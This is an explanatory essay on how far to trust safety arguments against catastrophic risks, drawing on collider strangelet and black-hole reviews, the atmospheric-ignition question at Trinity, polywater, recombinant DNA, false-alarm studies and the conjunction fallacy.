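Suppose that one in a thousand arguments that look this solid has a serious flaw. Suppose also that the catastrophe would still be very unlikely if this argument were flawed, again one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, so that P(X|A) was zero, the total would still be one in a million. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would make no difference either.

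When the reported risk is close to zero, the true risk can hardly be any lower, but it could be much higher if the argument is flawed. This holds even though flawed arguments in general can overstate a danger as easily as understate it. The same doubts about the argument would barely change a reported risk of 10%.

Retraction rates offer one check on the guess that one argument in a thousand fails. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of the medical database MEDLINE estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate should be higher. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hard sciences may do better than medicine, and people who write safety reports on world-ending risks presumably check their work more carefully than most.

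An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model with particular positions, speeds and masses, and then works out the numbers. The argument is sound if the theory is adequate for the purpose (T), the model is adequate too (M), and the calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

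Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that a patient's life may depend on the answer. Ord and colleagues infer that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. Software can introduce further errors. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists. The underlying theory can also be wrong, as it was when Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody knew then that radioactive decay was heating the planet from inside.

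Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, as an example of a failed model. They give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7 and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Only 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was the isotope lithium-6. The designers knew the relevant physics and how much was at stake, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

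### The strangelet argument at Brookhaven

Particle colliders are a good test of this reasoning, because physicists published their safety arguments and other physicists tried to refute them. In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and some people feared that it would make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in print that this was not credible. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), his reply seems to have started a second alarm, because it also discussed strangelets.

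A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. In the feared scenario, it would absorb nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth. The converted matter would convert more, much as copies of a replicator make further copies. Kent lists five conditions for this to happen: (1) strange matter is stable; (2) it is stable in negatively charged lumps, which attract nuclei; (3) RHIC can produce such a lump; (4) the lump survives the collisions that slow it down; and (5) it fuses with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing.

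Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used astronomical evidence to bound the risk. The Moon's survival was not enough evidence, because a cosmic ray that hits a body at rest sends the debris off at high speed, which makes a strangelet less likely to be captured, while two beams that meet head-on can leave it moving slowly. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any resulting strangelets, and newly forming stars would sweep them up. The stars would then be destroyed in explosions that astronomers would count as supernovae. From the number of supernovae observed, Dar and his colleagues concluded that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each year that RHIC ran.

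Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

The chance that the argument contains an error is more than a million times the figure it yields. An error would not by itself produce a strangelet, but the figure is still of very little use in deciding how worried to be.

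Kent found simpler mistakes. Dar and colleagues had written that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", although their bound allowed a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed in that time. Brookhaven's reviewers had written in the first version of their safety review that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew such remarks after Kent objected. The revised version, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, leaves open what risk would be acceptable. The reviewers considered the theoretical case against strangelets sufficient without any bound.

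Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a flaw in arguments that infer safety from our survival. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if some cosmic process sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, everyone alive would live in a region that had escaped and would look back on billions of years without an accident. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) extends this point to the Earth's geological record, where the same selection erases or distorts information.

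The flaw weakens the strangelet argument less than one might expect. If Mars had collapsed into strange matter, its pull on the other planets would still be detectable, and there would probably be people on Earth to detect it. The flaw matters most for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

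Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the argument by using the time at which the Earth formed. If catastrophes were frequent, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such events strike a given planet at most about once in a billion years. Since the relevant collisions happen at least a thousand times more often in nature than in accelerators, the yearly risk from accelerators would be below 10⁻¹².

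The repair contained an error too, as Kent showed in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that forms early, so its formation date is not evidence about the rate. The inference holds only for a catastrophe that would also have prevented the planet from forming, as vacuum decay would but a strangelet or an asteroid would not. Kent added that on the Brookhaven reviewers' most conservative assumptions the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes, keep the argument from the Earth's formation date for vacuum decay, and rely on the ages of planets and stars for the other catastrophes. They also say that their bounds do not cover disasters that become possible only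 with new technology, such as engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology.

### Why independent arguments help

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the case for the LHC's safety changed several times before the machine started. In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that on certain assumptions the LHC could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed this radiation, and the LHC might be the first machine to reveal it. The following year a pioneer of the theory questioned whether the radiation occurs. CERN then commissioned another study, and Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*,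 spent nine months building a case that does not depend on any one of these assurances.

There are reasons to think that tiny black holes decay almost instantly. If ordinary particles can combine into a black hole, the black hole can turn back into ordinary particles, and no known conservation law forbids it.

If the black holes did not decay, most would be electrically charged, since charged quarks would have formed them. Cosmic rays would have been making charged black holes too, and ordinary electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth or the Sun. Both bodies have survived, so a dangerous black hole would have to be stable and also lose its charge. But the known mechanism for losing charge relies on much the same quantum principles as decay, and nobody has a consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not decay.

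The final step of the argument assumes that the black holes would be neutral. Those made by cosmic rays would then fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, while a slow one from the LHC might stay, so the Earth's survival is no longer evidence of safety. How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a trapped black hole would not grow significantly in the lifetime of the solar system. If it is greater, black holes from cosmic rays would have lodged in white dwarfs, which are dense, burnt-out stars, and consumed them long before they reached the ages of a billion years or more that astronomers observe. The survival of white dwarfs rules out such black holes for every distance above about 15 ångströms, so the two arguments overlap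 between about 15 and 200 ångströms.

If three safety arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. Checking one argument three times achieves much less. New reviewers may catch a slip in the arithmetic, but if they accept the same theory and model, they also accept any errors in them. Suppose theory, model and calculation each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if repeated checks remove every error in the calculation, the theory and model still leave about a 0.2% chance that the argument fails. The LHC's builders experienced this problem in 2007, when one of its magnet units exploded during a test because the designers, and then four engineering reviews, had missed what the director of Fermilab, the laboratory that built the unit, called "some very simple balance of forces".

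The black hole arguments are in one respect better than independent, because the failure of one would make another more likely to hold. If quantum theory is wrong in a way that lets black holes last, it is probably also wrong about how they lose their charge, and then the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them. The people who checked the arguments were not all independent of CERN. Four of the five members of the safety group that reported in 2008, including Mangano and Ellis, were physicists in CERN's theory division. Giddings, as Johnson notes, was expecting a visiting position there. Ellis told a magazine in 2010 that the reviews had been "a foregone conclusion", meaning that the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter in the end. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate it, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism.

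Independent arguments are harder to find for replicators, because someone may be looking for a way round all of them. Waste heat and scarce sulphur may not be independent obstacles to grey goo, since an engineer skilled enough to save energy may also be skilled enough to do without sulphur, and a saboteur would search for a design that overcame both. The argument from white dwarfs doesn't have this weakness, because nobody can change the laws of gravity to defeat it.

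### How likely is disaster if the argument fails?

The hardest number to estimate in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the LHC, so they ask how low it would have to be. Suppose society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, P(X) must then stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If one argument in 10,000 of this quality is flawed, P(X|not A) has to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

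A physicist could answer that a higher figure needs an argument too. With the other numbers from the one-in-a-billion report unchanged, the result depends almost entirely on this choice:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One in ten | One in 10,000 |
| One in a thousand | One in a million |
| One in a million | One in 500 million |
| One in a billion | One in a billion |

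Two people can accept the formula and the same error rate and still end up a factor of 100,000 apart.

Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* offers a way to think about the missing number, which is to go back, when an argument fails, to what was reasonable to believe before hearing it. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a candidate in a two-way election one chance in a billion. If nothing else is known about the race, the reasonable starting point is 50%, so even a 1% chance that the model is broken leaves the candidate with about one chance in 200. In a lottery with a billion tickets, a model also gives a particular player one chance in a billion, and it may also be broken because somebody rigged the draw. But there is no reason to think the draw was rigged for this player rather than any other, so the estimate stays at one in a billion.

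The lottery example also shows that the formula's lower limit on a risk can be tiny. The overall probability can't fall below P(X|not A) × P(not A), but that product is large only if the catastrophe had some plausibility before anyone argued against it. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the objection that nobody could prove it safe to drop a pencil.

The initial probability of a catastrophe story depends on what else would have to go wrong. If the astronomical argument about strangelets fails, a catastrophe would still require all five of Kent's conditions to hold, and no observation of strange matter suggests that even the first does. Some of the steps in a replicator catastrophe already happen, since bacteria copy themselves, feed on organic matter and evolve. A safety argument about an altered bacterium therefore needs to be stronger than one about strangelets, and more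 depends on its being right.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the reported one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% still gives

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is a hundred times the reported figure.

Later writers have drawn different lessons from this kind of doubt. Johnson, a law professor, argues that judges asked to stop an experiment should reason qualitatively, because a very low calculated probability is virtually meaningless when the chance of an error in deriving it is so much greater. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, defends using rough numbers. Experts' probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but people have to choose with whatever estimates they have when doing nothing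 is itself one of the options. Johnson's complaint is justified when officials present the calculated figure as the whole risk. It is less convincing against someone who also estimates, however crudely, the chance that the argument is flawed, because that estimate shows where more research would help. In the one-in-a-billion example, adding a second, independent argument would reduce the estimated risk far more than calculating the first to another decimal place.

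Kent wanted this research to start well before anyone builds the machine. He thought society should agree in advance how small the risk must be, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should help decide whether anyone can guarantee that it is that small. As Kent understood it, the government had authorised the Brookhaven experiments partly because of the first version of the review. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version, although its authors had since revised it.

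## How were earlier catastrophe stories settled, and how long did it take?

Scientists have settled three catastrophe stories from the twentieth century: a nuclear explosion setting the atmosphere on fire, a new form of water consuming the oceans, and bacteria with foreign genes spreading disease. Each time, well-placed experts guessed the right answer early, but it took years longer to produce evidence that could convince someone who did not trust them.

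| | Who raised the alarm | What people did in the meantime | What closed the question | Years from alarm to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignition of the atmosphere** | A bomb designer, 1942 | Continued the work while a few colleagues did calculations | Measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse | About 10 |
| **Polywater** | A physicist, 1969 | Continued research without restrictions | Experiments with clean apparatus, which produced none | 3 to 4 |
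| **Recombinant DNA** | The researchers themselves, 1974 | Paused, then worked under graded containment | Tests on people and animals, and a growing safety record | About 5 |

Grey goo, for comparison, waited 14 years for its first numerical analysis.

### Ignition of the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a few theorists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build a nuclear bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a second kind of bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse. He asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. Each fusion would release energy that heated more air, and the burning might spread around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) mentions a related fear, that nitrogen might fuse with the hydrogen in water vapour.

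Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. They agreed that they needed further experiments to confirm that the air was safe. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate site.

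Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, checked Teller's reasoning and, according to Philip Ball in Nautilus, found unjustified assumptions in it. In a 1991 interview transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe recalled that ignition looked "just incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. But nobody measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets that day on whether the air would catch fire. The flash was so much longer and brighter than James Conant, one of the project's leaders, had expected that he briefly thought the air had caught fire.

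The fullest surviving argument is LA-602, a classified report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed thirteen months later, in August 1946. It compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose.

The energy gain comes from fusion. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The three assumed that every fusion released this much, although many would release less. They also assumed that any two nuclei with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion would fuse on contact.

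The loss comes from the electrons. Fast nuclei pass part of their energy to the electrons around them, and electrons that swerve past nuclei give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air. The result is a single ratio:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy released per second

A fire can sustain itself only if the ratio of losses to gains is below 1. At lower temperatures the losses are thousands of times the gains, but the ratio falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at around 10 MeV. That is more than 100 billion degrees, while the centre of the Sun is at about 15 million. Even so, in a comment reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the three found 1.6 a bit uncomfortably low, given how much they did not know.

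The size of the hot region provided a second argument. An alpha particle from the fusion travels about 57 metres through air before losing its energy. In a smaller fireball, most alpha particles would escape with their energy. To start a fire, a bomb would therefore have to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a recent essay on the report's physics, puts the Trinity bomb short of this by a factor of about 100 million.

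The report's abstract rules out a chain reaction in air even for much larger bombs. In a fireball that big, electrons would lose still more energy by colliding with light, according to a sentence that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes. But Wiescher and Langanke read the abstract as leaving some danger from those bombs, because the preceding sentence excludes the necessary temperatures only for the bombs "now under consideration".

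Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident on the last page. They left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They added that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactivity. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

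Physicists did that work over the next three decades. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group, under Gregory Breit, redo the analysis from first principles, and it reached essentially the same result. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take for a bomb to ignite the oceans. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as they contain, and the bomb would need a yield of about 20 million megatons, 400,000 times that of the largest ever tested.

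The answer was right, but people still disagree about whether the physicists had checked it well enough in 1945. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) objects that secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists had strong motives to find the bomb safe. Ord also notes that the same laboratory made an error at Castle Bravo nine years later, even though it had worked longer on that calculation and knew more about fusion. Ord thinks the physicists should have kept the chance of a major error below 1%. They could have used opposing teams, a method Ord and colleagues recommended in 2008.

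Castle Bravo gives more reason to doubt the designers than to doubt the safety argument. Their yield estimate was wrong by a factor of about three. An error of that size could wipe out a safety factor of 1.6, but it would hardly matter if the bomb was 100 million times too weak. The better reason for unease is that the detailed report came after the test. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

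LA-602 is also an example of a cautious calculation, because it deliberately exaggerates the danger wherever there is doubt. Ord points out that scientists often mean the opposite by a "conservative" assumption. In 1939 Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility of a chain reaction in uranium, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that the reaction would work and to take precautions.

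### The odds that people remember

Popular accounts of the Trinity test often include a probability. The best-known figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was "slightly less". Horgan's 2015 article and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* both give the odds as one in three million, which is one-ninth of three in a million.

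Buck's figure is doubtful too. Ball notes that many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. LA-602 reports ratios of energy and gives no probability of disaster.

A page from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes its then director, Jason Matheny, on the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He wrote that by one account Fermi put the chance as high as 10%, and that calculations came only after the Trinity test. But Bethe remembered that Fermi didn't believe it would happen and offered bets on it to relieve the tension. Bethe had also done the first calculation in 1942, before the test, though the detailed published argument is from 1946.

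Bethe's description of the risk changed. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In 1976, replying to the radiation physicist Horace Dudley, who had revived the alarm, he wrote that it was not a matter of probabilities but "simply impossible". Both statements can be correct. If nuclear bombs cannot ignite the air, no number of tests will do it, but before physicists discovered this, a careful person could reasonably assign ignition some small probability.

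### Polywater

In 1961 the Soviet physicist Nikolai Fedyakin noticed that water condensed inside very thin glass tubes had odd properties, and the chemist Boris Deryagin began studying it. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* reports that supporters described a liquid that did not evaporate, did not boil below 1,000°F (about 540°C) and began to freeze only at −40°. In 1969 the American chemist Ellis Lippincott and his colleagues measured its spectrum and concluded that the water molecules had linked into a polymer. They tested for contamination and found some, but according to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* the amounts seemed too small to explain the difference from ordinary water.

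Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, wrote the warning in *Nature*. If polywater was more stable than ordinary water, a speck of it might act as a seed and turn ordinary water into more polywater, much as a crystal grows. That would make it a replicator by the definition used for machines and bacteria. Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* quotes Donahoe as writing that scientists should treat it "as the most deadly virus until its safety is established", because once the seeds were in the soil it would be too late. Kurt Vonnegut had already used a similar idea in his 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle*, which ends with a shard of imaginary ice freezing the oceans solid.

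*Nature* printed several replies the same year, and Lippincott thought the danger was slight, according to Time's *Unnatural Water*. No authority restricted the work. The world's supply would still have filled little more than a thimble, but anyone with a vacuum chamber and some glass tubes could make more in two or three days.

One argument against the story needed no experiment. Water has seeped through narrow pores in quartz and other minerals for billions of years, so if a seed could form in a glass tube within days, one should have formed in nature long ago. Physicists later made the same kind of argument about particle colliders, and it has the same weakness.

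The experiments that ended the affair tested whether polywater existed, not whether it was dangerous. In 1970 Denis Rousseau, a sceptical American chemist, analysed his own sweat and found a spectrum much like that of polywater. Others examined samples with chemical tests and electron microscopes. According to Interesting Thing of the Day, every sample contained impurities, and no polywater appeared when researchers repeated the original work with scrupulously clean apparatus. Most scientists considered the matter closed by 1972, and Deryagin conceded in 1973.

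The chemists settled the question by showing that the stable, self-seeding form of water did not exist, which was quicker than working out how it would behave in the sea. They could do this because the story depended on a specific claim about material already in their laboratories. Nobody had shown that such a substance would be harmless, and Donahoe may even have been right about what it would do.

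### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 several papers showed that biologists could cut almost any DNA molecule and splice the pieces to DNA from another organism. Bacteria would then copy the result in huge numbers. Some of the researchers immediately worried that if someone put genes from a cancer-causing virus into *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, an escaped strain might spread cancer. Paul Berg of Stanford University had been planning a similar experiment and postponed it after a colleague objected.

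In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments until they could evaluate the hazards. Researchers complied, although only their colleagues' opinion bound them. In February 1975 biologists met for three days at Asilomar in California, with journalists present. Lewis writes in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* that most of those involved saw little risk in most of the experiments, but that they had little hard data and that few wanted to chance being catastrophically wrong.

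They replaced the pause with containment matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could survive only under laboratory conditions and DNA carriers that could multiply only in certain hosts. The experiments that looked most hazardous required the strictest combination of the two. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into detailed rules in 1976.

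Unlike the bomb designers, the biologists could test parts of their story safely. In 1975 British researchers reported that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, disappeared within days from the guts of volunteers who had swallowed it. This was evidence about whether an escaped strain would persist, but not about what it might do if it persisted.

At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin designed an experiment to give the feared event every chance to happen. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents and infects mice so readily that even a tiny amount leaves detectable antibodies. Their team inserted its complete DNA into K-12 under the highest level of containment. They fed the living bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them, then tested the animals for infection. In results published in 1979, bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected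 none of the mice. Some preparations with two copies joined end to end did cause infection when injected, but far less efficiently than the virus itself.

The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of the 1970s, and most work with E. coli K-12 moved to ordinary laboratories. Biologists were also learning that organisms have exchanged DNA for millions of years, so the new combinations were less novel than they had seemed. Lewis, writing 34 years after Asilomar, knew of no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA and concluded that the scientists who had seen no significant risk were right.

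James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it, and argued that the alarm had burdened useful research with rules against an imaginary danger. His view of the danger has held up well, but he had little evidence for it in 1974. The general pause lasted about seven months, and the stricter rules made some experiments slower and more expensive for several years. The biologists gained test results, and by Lewis's account the meeting helped persuade Congress that no further restrictions were necessary.

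Other critics thought the alarm ended too soon. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned in 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life", and objected to using a species that lives inside people. The biologist Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in 1979 that the polyoma results were less reassuring than publicized, since some of the constructs infected animals. The historian Susan Wright later argued that commercial and political pressure had hastened the relaxation of the rules. These critics were right that one virus in one weakened strain could not represent every experiment. But the volunteer studies, the natural exchange of DNA and years of uneventful work also supported relaxing the rules.

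Critics later also faulted the Asilomar organisers for regulating themselves without the public. The organisers had deliberately limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons, gene therapy and the patenting of organisms. Lewis thinks a wider agenda would have prevented any agreement on safety, but suggests that a parallel discussion with outsiders might have softened later disputes. Asilomar's method worked for one question that experiments could answer. It offers little help with malicious use, because tests on mice cannot rule that out.

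### Counting false alarms

Three cases are too few to show how often alarms turn out to be false. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms. They found only four in which a government had acted as a precaution against a risk that later evidence showed to be absent or negligible: saccharin, food irradiation, a feared swine flu pandemic in the United States in 1976, and southern corn leaf blight.

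The other 84 failed for various reasons. Some of the risks were real, while for others the scientific evidence was still unsettled or no regulator had acted. Hansen and Tickner concluded that opponents of precaution exaggerate how often it has misfired.

Their figures support that conclusion, but the sample consists of complaints about alarms, so the study measures how reliable the complainers were. Four out of 88 therefore does not mean that 95% of alarms are true. Finding the share of all alarms that are false would require a list of all alarms, including the many that people forgot within a month.

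Under the study's definition, polywater would not count, because nobody regulated it, and neither would the ignition of the atmosphere. A study of whether frightening predictions come true would have to include both. Opponents of precaution can object to leaving out unsettled cases, since a restriction on something safe does harm while scientists are still arguing. Tickner was a prominent advocate of precaution before the study, so a count by someone with the opposite sympathies would be a useful check.

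Two of the four genuine false alarms concerned replicators, a virus and a fungus. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. The false alarm therefore harmed people as well as wasting money. Because influenza can spread quickly, officials had to decide whether to vaccinate before they could know whether this strain would spread.

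### Replicators that people underestimated

In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toads might become a pest themselves, and the federal government banned further releases, but it lifted the ban the next year under pressure from Queensland. The toads did little to control the beetles and became a pest, as Froggatt had warned. They spread across northern Australia, where their poison kills native predators that try to eat them, and now number in the hundreds of millions.

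Computer scientists had some warning too. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student in California, showed that a self-copying program could gain full control of a shared computer in under an hour. The computer's administrators responded by banning further experiments of this kind on their system, which left the weakness in place.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers over the internet. He meant it to spread quietly, and it checked whether a machine was already running a copy before settling there. Morris realised that an administrator could block it by faking the answer, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up on the same machines until the machines could do little but run them. By a common estimate the worm reached about 6,000 computers,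 a tenth of those on the internet at the time.

Neither the toads nor the worm threatened humanity, and administrators cleaned up most of the worm's effects within days. These cases don't make a story about extinction more likely to be true, but they are evidence against the idea that people who release replicators usually overestimate the danger. Morris understood his own program better than anyone and still misjudged how fast it would multiply.

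### The alarms nobody could record

Tegmark and Bostrom found a selection effect in arguments from survival. It also applies to lists of past alarms, because if an alarm about human extinction had proved true, nobody would be left to record it.

If 1,000 planets like the Earth each faced ten catastrophe stories in turn, and each story had a 10% chance of being true and fatal, about 350 planets would survive all ten. If the chance were only 0.1%, about 990 would survive. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would record ten catastrophe stories and no extinctions, so they couldn't use that record to work out which chance applied to them. Philosophers disagree about whether the historians' being alive at all is evidence for the lower chance, but the record adds no evidence beyond their survival.

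Precaution can similarly make a true alarm look false. If a recombinant bacterium had been dangerous but containment had kept it from escaping, the public would still have seen an alarm followed by no disaster. To tell a false alarm from a prevented disaster, somebody has to study the danger itself, as Rowe and Martin did with their mice.

For the same reason, the Oak Ridge measurements, which could have revealed a danger without killing anyone, are better evidence about the atmosphere than the fact that the people who watched Trinity survived.

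Survivorship bias hides only disasters that leave no witnesses. If replicators often killed half of humanity, the survivors would know, so the absence of such events from the record is evidence that they are rare. People can also observe extinctions of other species. In 1977 officials introduced a predatory snail to the Pacific island of Moorea to control another introduced snail. Biologists documented how, within ten years, the predator wiped out the island's native *Partula* tree snails in the wild.

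## How much does a vivid and detailed story prove?

Past alarms are a poor guide to whether a new one is true, so people often judge a catastrophe story by how convincing it sounds. Detail does much of the convincing. Drexler's robots would seem more real if somebody added that the first of them escaped from a medical laboratory in Osaka through a faulty air filter. But every added detail is one more thing that has to be true. Robots could escape in many ways, and that air filter is only one of them. For any two claims A and B,

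P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

because every case in which both are true is a case in which B is true. Most people accept this rule when somebody explains it, but they often break it.

### Linda and the invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable, but 85% chose it. When Linda was described only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided this mistake. People seem to judge how well each statement fits Linda and report that as its probability.

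Expertise did little to prevent the error. Doctoral students in decision science made it 85% of the time when they ranked a longer list of statements about Linda. Practising physicians made it 91% of the time when they judged how likely symptoms were. They thought a patient with a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have partial paralysis and shortness of breath, a typical symptom, than to have partial paralysis at all. When students could win $10 by betting on one of the two statements about Linda, 56% still bet on the feminist bank teller.

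The forecasting experiments are closer to catastrophe stories. In April 1982, one group of students gave an average estimate of 2.2% for the chance of a flood in North America the next year that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group gave an average of 3.1% for an earthquake in California causing such a flood. That July, Tversky and Kahneman put a similar question to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union a 0.14% chance. The other gave a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break a 0.47% chance, more than three times as much. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that because each forecaster saw only one version, nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion.

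A motive has the same effect as a cause. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation, and 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the killing was given a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, the share rose to 50%.

Any students who had forgotten that earthquakes can cause floods had good reason to raise their estimate for floods after reading about the earthquake. But their estimate for all floods should still be at least as high as their estimate for floods caused by an earthquake. Similarly, Drexler's account of how a robot might live off plants can reasonably make a reader think disaster more likely than before, as long as the reader doesn't treat Drexler's version as more likely than disaster in general.

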